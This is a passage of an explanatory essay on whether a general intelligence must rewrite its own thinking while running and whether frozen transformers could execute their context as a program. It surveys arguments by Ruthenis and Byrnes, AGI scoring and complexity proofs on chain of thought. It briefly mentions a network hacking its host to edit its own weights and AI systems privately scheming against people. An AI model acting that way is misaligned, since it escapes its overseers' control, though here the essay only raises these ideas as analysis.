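# Must a general intelligence reprogram itself while it runs, and could a transformer do it?

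## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that continue text. A developer trains one over weeks or months and then freezes it, so the billions of numbers that training produced stay the same for every user and conversation. By contrast, a person who spends a year studying chemistry comes to think differently. Some writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, hold that a machine would need the same capacity to change its own thinking as it runs. If they are right, a frozen model can never be an AGI, however large it is. One reply is that a frozen model might treat its input text as a program, in which case new text would give it a new way of thinking without changing any of its numbers.

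### How a transformer learns and runs

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer multiplies them by large tables of numbers called the model's weights. The lists themselves are called activations, and they differ for every input. One trip through all the layers is a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token that might come next.

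Each layer does two jobs. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. From every token's activations the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query q with the key kᵢ of every token so far, turns the matches into proportions aᵢ that add up to 1, and returns a blend of the values:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ is proportional to exp(q · kᵢ)

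(Real models also divide q · kᵢ by a constant.) Attention lets the word "she" draw on a name forty tokens back. A small feed-forward network then works on each token's list separately. Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, compare attention to a computer's memory and the feed-forward network to its processor. Attention fetches whatever in memory is most similar to the query, whereas an ordinary computer needs an exact address. The feed-forward network then computes a new state from what attention fetched.

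Training begins with random weights. The model processes a stretch of real text and gives some probability p to the token that actually came next, and the training software computes a penalty, or loss, of −ln p. At p = 0.10 the loss is about 2.30; at p = 0.11 it would be 2.21. Calculus shows, for each weight w, which way a small nudge would lower the loss L, and the software makes that nudge:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

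Here η is a small step size. This update is called gradient descent, and developers repeat it over trillions of tokens. Later training on conversations or on problems with checkable answers adjusts the weights by the same kind of step.

Inference, which means running the trained model, normally involves no such steps. One forward pass over the context (all the text available to the model at that moment) gives the probabilities, and the surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again. Because each output becomes part of the next input, a model can write out intermediate results and use them later, as a person uses scratch paper. Researchers call such working text a chain of thought. Once the user closes the conversation, the activations are gone and the weights are unchanged.

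### Fixed circuits, changeable programs

Early electronic computers had a similar-looking limitation. Operators had to re-plug cables on a board to give some of them a new job. In 1945 John von Neumann described a design that keeps instructions in the same electronic memory as data. The Manchester Baby, the first electronic machine built on this stored-program principle, ran its first program on 21 June 1948 with 1,024 bits of memory. The circuits of such a machine always repeat the same cycle of fetching an instruction and carrying it out, so what the machine computes depends on what is in memory. Because instructions and data share that memory, a running program can overwrite its own instructions without any change to the wiring.

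The interpreter claim is that a transformer can work like this, with its weights as the circuits and its context as the memory. More exactly, the claim is that gradient descent can find fixed weights that execute input text as a program. This needs evidence that such weights exist and different evidence that training can find them. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) addresses whether they exist. It describes a 13-layer transformer that, run in a loop, carries out instructions from its input sequence, which "acts as a punchcard" and holds both the instructions and working memory. However, the weights were chosen by hand rather than learned through gradient descent.

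Ordinary training has produced something that at least resembles an interpreter. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay on the *scaling hypothesis* pointed out that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from that year, had learned to follow directions and to pick up new tasks from a few examples in its context. This is called in-context learning, which means getting better at a task from examples or instructions in the context, with no change of weights. A weak interpreter would behave this way, but a model that had met thousands of similar tasks in training, and needed the examples only to identify the right one, would too.

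Poggio and Buchet also call the transformer a programmable computer, but they locate the program in the weights and treat gradient descent as the programmer. Taken alone, that describes a machine whose program is finished when training ends, which is what critics of frozen models object to. The two pictures are still compatible, because a fixed program can run other programs, as a Python interpreter does. The open question is how much of what gradient descent writes into the weights works like an interpreter.

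### The two claims side by side

The necessity claim is that an AGI must change its own problem-solving machinery at inference time. The claim appeals partly because of how people handle unfamiliar subjects. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 post, Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the forum LessWrong, describes human thought as able to model any mathematical object and to chunk many objects into one. People can treat a long run of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market, and then reason with the new concept as easily as with the old ones.

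The necessity claim is about what any AGI must be like, while the interpreter claim is about what one training method can find in one kind of network. Either could be true without the other. If the interpreter claim is true, a model that writes a page of instructions, reads it back and follows it has changed its problem-solving machinery the way a stored-program computer does when it writes to its own memory. The necessity claim, even if correct, would then not rule out frozen models, because they would meet the requirement through text.

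Anyone who insists that only weights count as machinery would need to explain what a skill in the weights can do that the same skill, written down and executed, cannot. There may be good answers. Interpreted programs tend to run slowly, and a context has limited room, but these are limits on speed and size that engineers can measure.

Being an interpreter does not make a system close to an AGI. The Manchester Baby could run any program that fitted in its memory, but it was still a slow calculator. Something has to come up with a good program, and in a system that reprograms itself, the model has to do that as well as run it. The interpreter claim removes one objection to frozen models but does not show that they are competent.

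There is also some confusion over what would make this route to AGI exotic. It could be that an ordinary transformer, trained in the ordinary way, ends up with unusual weights that run text as code, or that the architecture has some part ordinary transformers lack, such as weights that keep updating during use. Ruthenis expected a new architecture. A later post, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023), denies that language models are "AGI-complete", a term for an architecture or training method that is enough to produce AGI without a further basic idea. In the discussion below it, Ruthenis allowed that a language model might also reach AGI inside a clever scaffold, which is ordinary software that stores notes, calls tools and feeds text back to the model. Ruthenis thought this would probably take too much computing power to be practical, so that a new architecture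 would come first, but called this a hunch.

### Three places where a running system can change

Suppose a friend invents a card game in which sevens beat kings. You hear the rules once and keep them in your head as you play. A language model does something comparable when a user pastes the rules into its context. The rules change its activations, and when a seven comes up, attention can pull in the line about sevens. This is activation-level change, which needs no preparation and vanishes when the user clears the context.

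Suppose that after a few hands of a card game you write down a tip to keep the sevens until the trumps run out, and you read it before each trick. A model makes the same text-level change when it writes the tip into its chain of thought, or into a file that a scaffold adds to its context the next day. The text can also be code. A model might write a short program that searches for the best card, run it, find a bug and rewrite it. The model still has to process the note through its activations each time it uses it, but the note is now also stored outside the network, where it can outlast the conversation and someone can open and correct it.

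By the end of the winter, you can play the new card game without the note. The equivalent for a model is weight-level change. Someone trains the model by gradient descent on records of past games, and afterwards it plays well from an empty context. Normally a developer does this between releases, but test-time training does it while the model is in use. The larger goal is continual learning, which means gaining lasting new knowledge and skill after deployment without losing the old. For example, the model should learn the new card game without forgetting bridge.

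The line between activations and weights is blurrier than the card game suggests. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, redescribe the transformer as a set of simple networks in which outputs computed from the current input set the weights of other networks. A little algebra shows how such a reading is possible. Take the attention formula above and use the plain match q · kᵢ in place of the proportion aᵢ. The output becomes

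(q · k₁)v₁ + … + (q · kₙ)vₙ = Mq, where M = v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

M is a table of numbers that multiplies q exactly as a weight table would, except that the model computes it from the context. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi and Wunder, 2025) starts from the related finding that a prompt's influence corresponds mathematically to an implicit update of the weights. So whether a frozen model "changes its weights" as it reads depends partly on what we count as a weight. But there is a real difference in how long the change lasts, because M disappears with the context, while an update by gradient descent stays until someone overwrites it.

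### What counts as AGI

Lasting change matters here because some definitions of AGI require it. The most detailed of these is in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines an AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The paper turns this into a score using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Ten abilities count for 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. One of the ten is long-term memory storage.

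In the memory tests, the AI must use material it met in an earlier session, with external tools switched off. In one example it learns an arbitrary cipher and must encrypt a message with it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another it learns a three-step routine for cleaning up a dataset and must apply it on request after a week's worth. In other tests it must summarise stories, name faces and recall a list of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% on memory storage, though the total score rose from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5. Those results date from October 2025, but any frozen model on its own would also score 0%, because it keeps nothing from one session to the next. It can score at most 90 of the 100 points, so it is not an AGI by this definition.

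Hendrycks and colleagues criticize the ways practitioners work around the gap. They call the use of very long contexts a "contortion", in which working memory stands in for storage. This takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that build up days or weeks of material. They also say that systems that look things up in a database have "amnesia". They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights based on experience, perhaps a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra weights attached to the main ones. They offer this only as one form that memory might take, since their definition requires durable storage but does not specify where it must be. Whether a frozen model with a notes file would pass depends on whether the examiner treats the file as part of the AI or as a tool to switch off. The rule about tools, whose only example is internet search, does not quite settle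 this.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent. This is a fair objection to the total score, which can be high even when the memory score is zero. It matters less for the definition, because a system must score full marks to qualify.

Even so, the memory section is a poor proxy for the necessity claim. Most of its points are for remembering things such as names, plots and phone numbers, which a person can do without changing how they think. Learning a procedure and keeping it comes closest to self-reprogramming, and it is worth 1% of the total. Another 1%, under reasoning, is for a card-sorting test in which the AI must work out a hidden rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 also scored zero on that test,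 but no fixed feature of its design forces that result, because the whole test fits inside one context.

Other people judge general intelligence by results, which makes the question empirical. Under the 2023 post, Ruthenis described what would count as strong evidence against the view that language models fall short of general intelligence. An AI writing software would run into an unsolved mathematical problem, recognise it, derive new theory with layers of new concepts built on one another, and finish with a working program. It would have to do such things routinely and in most fields, without much human tailoring. A frozen model with a good scaffold could pass that test and still score zero on long-term memory storage.

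## Arguments that a general intelligence must rewrite itself

Thane Ruthenis stated the necessity claim most plainly in the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. A reader asked whether Ruthenis had in mind systems designed differently from today's, because nothing in ordinary training lets one part of a network edit the rest. The reader could think of two far-fetched exceptions. A network might hack the computer it runs on and edit its own weights, or gradient descent might produce an interpreter for English text, so that a model controls its own next steps by choosing what to write. Ruthenis replied that AGI more or less needed some ability to reprogram itself at inference time. If transformers could reach AGI at all, which Ruthenis thought unlikely, it would take something about as exotic as that interpreter.

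### Why a general mind would need new concepts

Ruthenis argues that the world is too big to fit in any agent's mind, so an agent must work with summaries. The world can be summarized; for example, a person can predict where a ball will land without tracking its particles. But each level of summary has its own rules. Knowing grammar is little help in deciding how a story should end, and knowing physics does not make anyone good at politics. Because an agent cannot know what the next level will be like, Ruthenis concludes that it must be able to model anything and then plan with the new model. On this view, a machine either has general intelligence or lacks it, as with universal computation.

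Ruthenis uses noughts and crosses as an example. If you forgot the game entirely, were told the rules and had an hour to think, you would probably easily beat a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis points out that you would do this by noticing from the rules that the centre square is valuable, not by playing thousands of random games in your head. A system without this ability would need practice, or a round of gradient descent, before it could do anything useful with a new concept.

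The example is good, but it does not favour any particular kind of change. You need only a few rules of thumb for the hour, which you could hold in mind or write on a card. So the argument supports a broad version of the necessity claim, that a general system must produce new methods as it runs, but it gives no reason to think those methods have to end up in the weights. The step to "anything at all" is also a big one. An agent that could model most of what it met and failed on the rest would not be universal, but it might still be formidable.

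One commenter doubted that a yes-or-no property captures the whole phenomenon and suggested the sum of a geometric series as a better analogy:

a + ar + ar² + … = a/(1 − r)

In Ruthenis's picture, let a be the number of concepts a system gets from outside and r the number of further concepts each one leads to. The total number of concepts is then 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when r is 0.8 and 10a when r is 0.9. Every burst of invention dies out until r reaches 1, when invention sustains itself and the total has no limit. This threshold is real, but a system just below it already gets a great deal from its own thinking. An observer would see steady improvement for a long time before invention became self-sustaining.

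### The invented variable

Ruthenis's case against language models rests on a guess about how they work. When a prompt sets an invented variable, "vulpnftj", to −1 and then asks for 3 + vulpnftj, language models answer 2, although the word almost certainly never appeared as a variable in their training text. Ruthenis suggests that a model has something like a table of variable names and values, and that it fills in a row when it reads the prompt. This is learning of a sort, because the model uses new information from the prompt. But in his account, gradient descent created the table, and the model can only fill it in.

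Ruthenis then proposes that language models do everything this way. In this account, a model's problem-solving modules form a tree. Near the bottom is a module for learning the name of a variable. Above it is one for solving arithmetic equations, with a blank for the equation, and above that is one for equations in general, with blanks that can set it up for arithmetic or calculus. Higher still is a module for mathematical reasoning. Neighbouring trees cover philosophy, physics and literary analysis. If a user asks what Genghis Khan would have said about the meaning of life, the model combines what it has on Genghis Khan with what it has on thirteenth-century philosophy. This may be a new combination of existing modules, but the model has no way to make more modules. Ruthenis therefore credits language models with a lot of crystallized intelligence, meaning stored knowledge and skill, but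 no fluid intelligence, meaning the ability to work out unfamiliar problems.

Whether the modules form a closed set depends on what can fill a blank. In the vulpnftj example, it is a number. Suppose instead that a prompt defines florbing a number as doubling it and adding 1, defines gronking as florbing twice, and asks for the gronk of 3. Florbing 3 gives 7, and florbing 7 gives 15. A model that gets this right has put a procedure into a blank and used it to define another procedure. If it can keep doing this with definitions of any length, it is making new modules out of text. Its fixed part then works like a Python interpreter, which also handles every program in ways its designers settled beforehand. If it fails after two or three layers of definition, Ruthenis's picture is about right. The crucial premise that the modules form a closed set is therefore a claim about what models learn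 in training, and the vulpnftj example cannot establish it.

Ruthenis conceded that a model able to treat any string as a variable has learned something more general than its examples, and that a model that has mastered a hundred board games may manage the next. In the limit, Ruthenis wrote, this goes "all the way to full general intelligence", perhaps because the number of truly different kinds of problem is finite. The remaining objection is that the current approach may be "ruinously inefficient".

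In the comments, Ruthenis compared the approach to writing out a table of every possible question with its answer, though he granted that language models are not quite that bad. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No model stores a table anywhere near that size, so any model that works must rely on rules that each cover a huge number of cases. Whether a tall enough tree is practical depends on how many cases each rule covers and how much data it takes to find the rules, and the tree picture gives no estimate of either.

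Ruthenis also explains why it is hard to expose a model's limits with a test. If a model plays a newly invented board game well, the game may be so similar to two familiar ones that blending their strategies is enough. Similarly, a biologist who lacks some piece of physics may have to reinvent it to make a discovery, while a model trained on both subjects can combine them. A problem that couldn't be solved by combining existing knowledge in this way would defeat most people too. This is a fair warning against reading much into a single success. But it also makes the theory very hard to refute, because people build new concepts out of old ones too, and a critic can call almost any success a recombination.

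In 2023 Ruthenis put the chance that GPT-4 already had fluid intelligence, or was a weak form of AGI, at under 2%, though there was no agreed way to test this. Other commenters were less sure. One pointed to research in which learning algorithms seemed to emerge inside language models. Ruthenis answered that the papers probably did not show what they seemed to, and that a method can be general in the limit without becoming general on a finite amount of data. Another commenter expected a good test to find a modest amount of fluid intelligence, rising fairly smoothly from model to model. A third proposed inventing new mathematical structures and asking models to prove things about them, and Ruthenis agreed that a proper test would look something like that.

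### A low threshold

The commenter cfoster0 drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with universal computation. A system needs very little to be capable of universal computation. Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells by looking at each cell and its two neighbours, and in principle it can run any program. So can a computer with only one kind of instruction. Once a machine has this capability, further improvement comes mostly from more memory and better programs. cfoster0 suggested that cognition may also have minimal requirements, and that machines may have met them as early as the recurrent neural networks of about 1995. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) prove that chaining a language model's output is enough for universal computation, which reduces the problem to finding a suitable prompt.

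Ruthenis answered that if generality were that easy to achieve, the hand-written AI programs of the last century would have succeeded. Researchers would have found the simple general algorithm and would now use it for everything from sorting lists to recognising images. Ruthenis argued that general intelligence is useful only when it has a complicated model of the world to work on, so it would not help a small network. But cfoster0 had not said that generality makes anything easy. Somebody still has to find good programs for a universal machine, by trial and error, training, careful engineering or learning from earlier generations.

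This led cfoster0 to a rival account, in which people are so capable because of the content their minds have accumulated, rather than their architecture or learning algorithm. General architectures and algorithms are both old, and some of the algorithms have disappointed. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with every computable model of the world, is as general as an agent can be, but cfoster0 knew of no practical approximation that had produced matching gains. In humans, on this account, the content grew because language and culture let people keep and combine what they had worked out. Ruthenis replied that general intelligence is precisely the algorithm that produces such content. cfoster0 thought that any strategy broad enough to fit that description, such as the scientific method, leaves out the details that matter most.

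The low bar is a good answer to the claim that a frozen model could never, in principle, run the right program, but it doesn't address whether the model will come up with that program. The dispute over content matters more for that question. If cfoster0 is right, a model trained on most of what people have written starts out with most of what it needs and can add more by writing. If Ruthenis is right, more text will not help until training also finds the algorithm that makes new concepts usable. Ruthenis eventually suggested that the two of them would get no further without mathematical frameworks and experiments.

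### What gradient descent might not discover

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had raised a related worry in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020). He began with AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which chooses moves with the help of Monte Carlo tree search. This method explores many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the promising ones. DeepMind's engineers wrote the search by hand, and Byrnes doubted that gradient descent would discover it in an ordinary network.

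Even if it did, Byrnes thought, the network would run the search very inefficiently. A graphics chip performs many multiplications at once. The network would have to use them to imitate a computer that works one step at a time, then use that imitation to run a search that could have run in parallel from the start. Byrnes guessed, with low confidence, that this might be a million times less efficient than DeepMind's own code. If AGI depends on a process like this, a network could be capable of it in principle but too inefficient to be useful.

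The process he had in mind was a search through generative models, which can produce or predict examples of a thing. To recognise a handwritten digit, a program can keep one generative model for each of the ten digits and find which one best accounts for the image. If none fits, it can keep searching, just as a person might stare at a photograph for a minute before spotting a camouflaged animal. The same approach helps with invention. It is fairly easy to work out what a given arrangement of lenses will do but very hard to come up directly with one that makes a better microscope, so an inventor tries many arrangements in the mind.

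Byrnes hypothesised that GPT-3 had learned to approximate this kind of search, with each layer able to do roughly one step of it. That would explain how the model could handle human concepts so well, but it would also mean that the search stopped after a fixed number of steps, however hard the problem, because GPT-3 has only 96 layers. New concepts would also be a problem. Byrnes's example was quantum capacitance, an idea from physics. A model trained on many texts that use the term would use it properly, but he was sceptical that one good explanation in the training data would be enough, and more sceptical that a model could invent the concept. He had little doubt that activations adapt quickly to whatever text comes in, but he thought this could take a model only a couple of steps beyond the concepts that people commonly use in its training data.

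Byrnes gave all this with "very low confidence", and in 2023 he added a note telling readers not to assume that he still agreed with it. The point about tree search combines a claim about what training finds with a claim about efficiency. Both are weaker for a model with tools, because a frozen model that can write code can run the search as a program on ordinary hardware, at full speed, instead of inside its own layers. The efficiency penalty would still apply where every step of the search needs the model's own judgement, such as when weighing up possible proofs or designs. The limit of "a couple of steps" is a guess at a quantity, and could be right for one generation of models and wrong for the next.

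### Thinking in text

The fixed number of layers limits how many successive steps a model can take in a single forward pass, but a model that reasons in writing makes many passes. If a 96-layer model writes a thousand tokens, its successive steps can run through 96,000 layers. Only one written token links the end of each pass to the beginning of the next, which may make this reasoning inefficient.

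The argument came up again in the comments on *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, the post in which Ruthenis denied that language models are AGI-complete. Some researchers had argued that language models show no sign of private scheming, and that the fear of AI systems plotting against people was therefore overdone. Ruthenis accepted their description of the models but concluded that such models are not general intelligences, because people do plot in private and rethink their values, and a general intelligence must be able to do the same. Ruthenis placed the burden of proof on anyone who believed that current methods scale to AGI. The weak point of this argument is that humans are the only example of general intelligence, so we cannot tell which of their features are essential to it and which are incidental.

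A commenter named Ryan objected that a model might be unable to do any serious planning within a forward pass and still automate all human research, because it could plan in text. Ryan put the chance of research automation arriving in this form at about 15%. Another commenter thought it much more likely, arguing that designs that train efficiently tend to do little in each pass and that a chain of thought makes up for it. Ruthenis replied that no system could automate research without being able to plan, but Ryan's scenario already had the agent as a whole planning in text. Their remaining disagreement was largely about how much computing power such an agent would need, on which Ruthenis had only a hunch. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) still expected that no known line of improvement would be enough for AGI, but was by then not fully committed to the view and was waiting to see how agents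 and longer reasoning at inference time turned out.

### Imitating a learner

By 2026 Byrnes had a new argument, that a model trained to imitate people could not pick up the human ability to keep learning. He distinguishes keeping track of information, such as a user's name or the state of a project, from gaining knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about the world and acting in it. AlphaZero gains knowledge when it starts from random weights and becomes an expert by playing against itself, with nobody to copy. So does a person who spends twenty years in a new career. Byrnes complains that proposals for longer contexts or better note-taking mostly address the loss of information.

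His main thought experiment uses the deep Q-network, a system from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games. For each possible move a in a situation s, the network estimates a value Q(s, a), which is roughly the number of points it can expect from then on. After a move, the learning software adjusts the weights so that the estimate shifts towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the number of points just scored, s′ is the new situation, "max" picks out the best next move a′, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later points count for less. Repeating this a million times turns random moves into skilled play.

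Byrnes imagines training a transformer to predict the moves of such a network while the network learns Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks. The transformer is then frozen and plays by repeatedly predicting the next move. It may well play as the original network did at some stage of its learning. But the original improved because software kept changing its weights. To keep improving in the same way with fixed weights, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of every update in its activations, and Byrnes does not believe that it could.

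Byrnes contrasts this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no real computer could carry out. It considers every possible program and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. One of those programs is the deep Q-network with its update rule, and enough data would single it out. Training a transformer searches only among settings of the transformer's weights, and at best it finds the setting that most closely matches the deep Q-network. In practice, Byrnes says, the only way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out, with code that changes the weights. He thinks the same holds for people. A language model may be good at imitating Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but it cannot imitate the learning in between, at least not in a way that would extend to years of building a field that is missing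 from the training data.

Byrnes says the transformer's task is impossible, even with 10,000 forward passes of chain of thought. But a model with unlimited room to write could, in principle, write out the calculations for every update. Suppose the game-playing network has a million weights and the model needs one token to write each new value. One update then takes a million tokens, and a million updates take a trillion. Byrnes is right that nobody will do this, but the reason is that it would take more than 300 years at 100 tokens a second.

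A good learner would write down a short rule, where one exists, instead of copying the updates one by one. Someone who had watched Breakout for a minute, for example, could write "keep the bat under the ball" and avoid most of the million updates. The argument therefore works only if no short text can replace what the updates produce. That is probably false for Breakout, but it may well be true for twenty years of experience in surgery or mathematics, so the argument is stronger there.

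The argument also covers less than it may seem to. Developers train models by trial and error on checkable problems as well as by imitation, and a model might acquire ways of learning through trial and error that nobody had shown it. Byrnes's doubts about fixed weights would still apply to such a model, but his point about imitation would not. He is also wary of experiments on "algorithm distillation", which seem to show a transformer successfully imitating a learner. He warns readers against concluding that language models are dumb or that they could never scale to superintelligence. He believes that developers could not turn the later stages of training into real continual learning, but he does not argue for this. One commenter suggested letting a model learn something in context, training it on the results, and repeating the cycle. Byrnes answered that if this worked, the learning would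 come from the code that gathers data and runs gradient descent, not from imitation. Such a system would fall outside his argument, but its weights would no longer be frozen.

### The textbook and the sealed data centre

Byrnes has another thought experiment that does not depend on imitation. In it, someone pastes a huge textbook on a new science, unlike anything a model has met in training, into the model's context and leaves the weights unchanged. In his opinion, the model could "absolutely not" understand the field, criticise it and build on it.

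Byrnes then imagines a data centre that houses a country's worth of geniuses, with a virtual world to live in and no contact with the outside. After the equivalent of a hundred years, they would have developed new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Byrnes reasons that if language models cannot build on a single unfamiliar textbook, a longer context will not enable them to make a century of such progress. He allows that future language models might match what human geniuses could do in a minute, because learning from examples in the context can imitate a small number of weight updates.

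Two comparisons illustrate this argument. No system of notes could replace the twenty years a 15-year-old would need to become a world expert, and no context could turn GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, into GPT-5. Both statements are hard to dispute, but they concern weak starting points, whereas the interpreter claim is about the best weights that training can find. The 15-year-old has not yet learned what the experts know, while a large model has trained on much of what they wrote. GPT-2 was poor at following even moderately complex instructions, so it would have made a poor interpreter for any program.

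A commenter on Byrnes's argument pointed out that if a system became an expert by continual learning and someone then froze its weights, it would still be an expert the next day. So if frozen models lack true understanding or creativity, being frozen cannot be the whole reason, because a snapshot of a good enough learner would have those qualities. The snapshot would fall behind only as the world and the field moved on. On this view, the disagreement is about how long a frozen model can keep up. Byrnes accepts that it can for a minute but not for a century, and most real work lies somewhere between. A developer can also catch up by training a new model every few months, at least on knowledge that has become public. Falling behind would be a bigger problem in a long project inside one company, where the developer never sees what the model has worked out.

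In the sealed data centre example, most of the founders would die or retire over the hundred years, and the new sciences would survive largely in writing. Newcomers would have to learn them from books and colleagues before adding anything, which takes people years and changes their brains. A frozen model would have the same library but would have to get by on reading it. The argument therefore depends on whether reading can replace those years of study. The textbook example already raised that question, so the data centre example, though more striking, adds no further evidence.

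### A database and a fixed reader

Another commenter gave Byrnes a much simpler example. A user tells an agent their favourite colour, and the agent stores it in a database. The model's weights never change, but it has been trained to look things up, so it can retrieve the colour later. Byrnes replied that this was definitely not continual learning in his sense, though he did not mind what other people called it. The commenter thought his definition was arbitrary, because such a system might one day fill its database with a thousand textbooks' worth of new, usable knowledge.

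A favourite colour is information under Byrnes's distinction, and he is right that storing more such facts does not make a system think differently. But if the model could write the thousand textbooks, find the right chapter and work from it as well as someone who had studied the subject, it would have gained knowledge without any change in its weights. Defining knowledge to exclude this would not settle what the system could do. The commenter, though, has assumed the hard part, which is that a model with fixed weights can use a page about an unfamiliar subject as well as it uses a page about a colour.

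Byrnes's examples usefully separate remembering a fact from acquiring a skill, and the frozen expert shows that having a skill is different from being able to gain more. But thought experiments cannot establish how much a model learns from a textbook in its context compared with training on the same book, or how quickly the difference grows as the subject becomes less familiar. Byrnes's "absolutely not" is a prediction about that comparison, and an experiment with a real model and a real textbook could test it.

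## Proofs about what fixed weights can compute

Theorists can partly answer how far a frozen model can get by treating a transformer as an abstract machine, holding its weights constant and proving which problems it can solve. The interpreter claim raises three separate questions that people often confuse: whether weights exist that execute whatever program the input contains, whether a network with those weights would run with a tolerable amount of compute, and whether gradient descent would find them. Nearly all the proofs address the first question.

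### What one forward pass can do

A longer prompt does not give a model more layers. It gives each layer more work, which the layer does side by side.

Complexity theory describes such machines as circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from input to output, so it counts the steps that must happen one after another. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Their gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

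Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it computes with numbers of about log n bits for an input of n tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain the usual argument, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit. Attention averages values from many tokens, and MAJORITY gates can do that at constant depth. Because the number of layers is also constant, joining their circuits gives a single circuit of constant depth. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, found that the limit holds even at precision far beyond what is practical.

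TC⁰ includes sorting, multiplication and long division. Merrill and Sabharwal describe it as the problems that enough parallel processors could solve in constant time. They think the same design that makes transformers easy to train at scale also causes this limit, and they expect any equally parallel design to have similar limits.

The difficulty comes with tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose someone rearranges a row of five cups n times. Theorists widely conjecture that no TC⁰ circuit can work out the final order for every n. Running an arbitrary program for n steps is at least as hard. If TC⁰ circuits could do it, they could solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in a reasonable time. So there is almost certainly no interpreter that can finish any program in a single pass.

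This statement is about growth and doesn't give a length at which a 96-layer model must fail. A network could combine the cup rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand rearrangements would take ten rounds and a million would take twenty, so 96 layers might be enough for any prompt the model will ever see. Byrnes worries that a search inside the network stops after a fixed number of steps. That worry has more force for problems that nobody knows how to break up this way, such as running arbitrary programs.

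### What writing adds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much the extra passes of a chain of thought expand what a transformer can compute, depending on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input.

If a model given n input tokens may write only about log n tokens before answering, or about ten for a 1,000-token input, it gains little. Kolaitis and Sengupta list results showing that such a model stays inside TC⁰. If it may write about n tokens, it can solve the cup problem by writing down the new order after each rearrangement. It can also compute anything that an ordinary computer can compute in time proportional to n, but nothing that needs more than about n² steps. If the number of tokens it may write can grow as any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the model can solve exactly the problems in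 P. An ordinary computer can solve these problems in a time that grows as a power of n, and theorists usually treat them as the feasible ones. With no limit on writing, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer.

The claim that extra writing takes a model beyond TC⁰ rests on the unproved assumption that P contains problems outside TC⁰. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows without that assumption that writing helps models whose numbers have a fixed number of bits. One pass of such a model can do no more than a constant-depth circuit without MAJORITY gates, and those circuits provably cannot solve the cup problem. The model still cannot solve it by writing only a few tokens, but it can if the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input's length.

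The general assumption was still open in August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey. AI systems then settled a long list of problems in complexity theory, but apparently not this one. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists theoretical results the company released in October, has no entry that separates TC⁰ from P. In November both Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. That result is about circuits that add and multiply, and it does not separate TC⁰ from P either. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), and a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether TC⁰ equals P.

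Wide belief in a conjecture is weaker support than it once seemed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic puzzles, turned out to be false in 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says this lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP then raised it to 96%. If TC⁰ equals P, a single pass of a wide enough transformer could do more than anyone now expects. That would strengthen the case for frozen models, so the interpreter claim does not depend on TC⁰ ≠ P.

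### A program in the prompt

A small example shows how fixed weights can follow changeable instructions. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that sits on one cell at a time, and a state, which is a label such as A or B. A table of rules tells it what to do for each combination of state and symbol. Suppose a prompt contains the tape 101 and this table:

- In state A, on 0: write 1, move right, stay in A.
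- In state A, on 1: write 0, move right, stay in A.
- In state A, on a blank: stop.

The model starts at the left and writes a short record of each step.

| Step | State and symbol | Action from the table | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 1 | write 0, move right | 001 |
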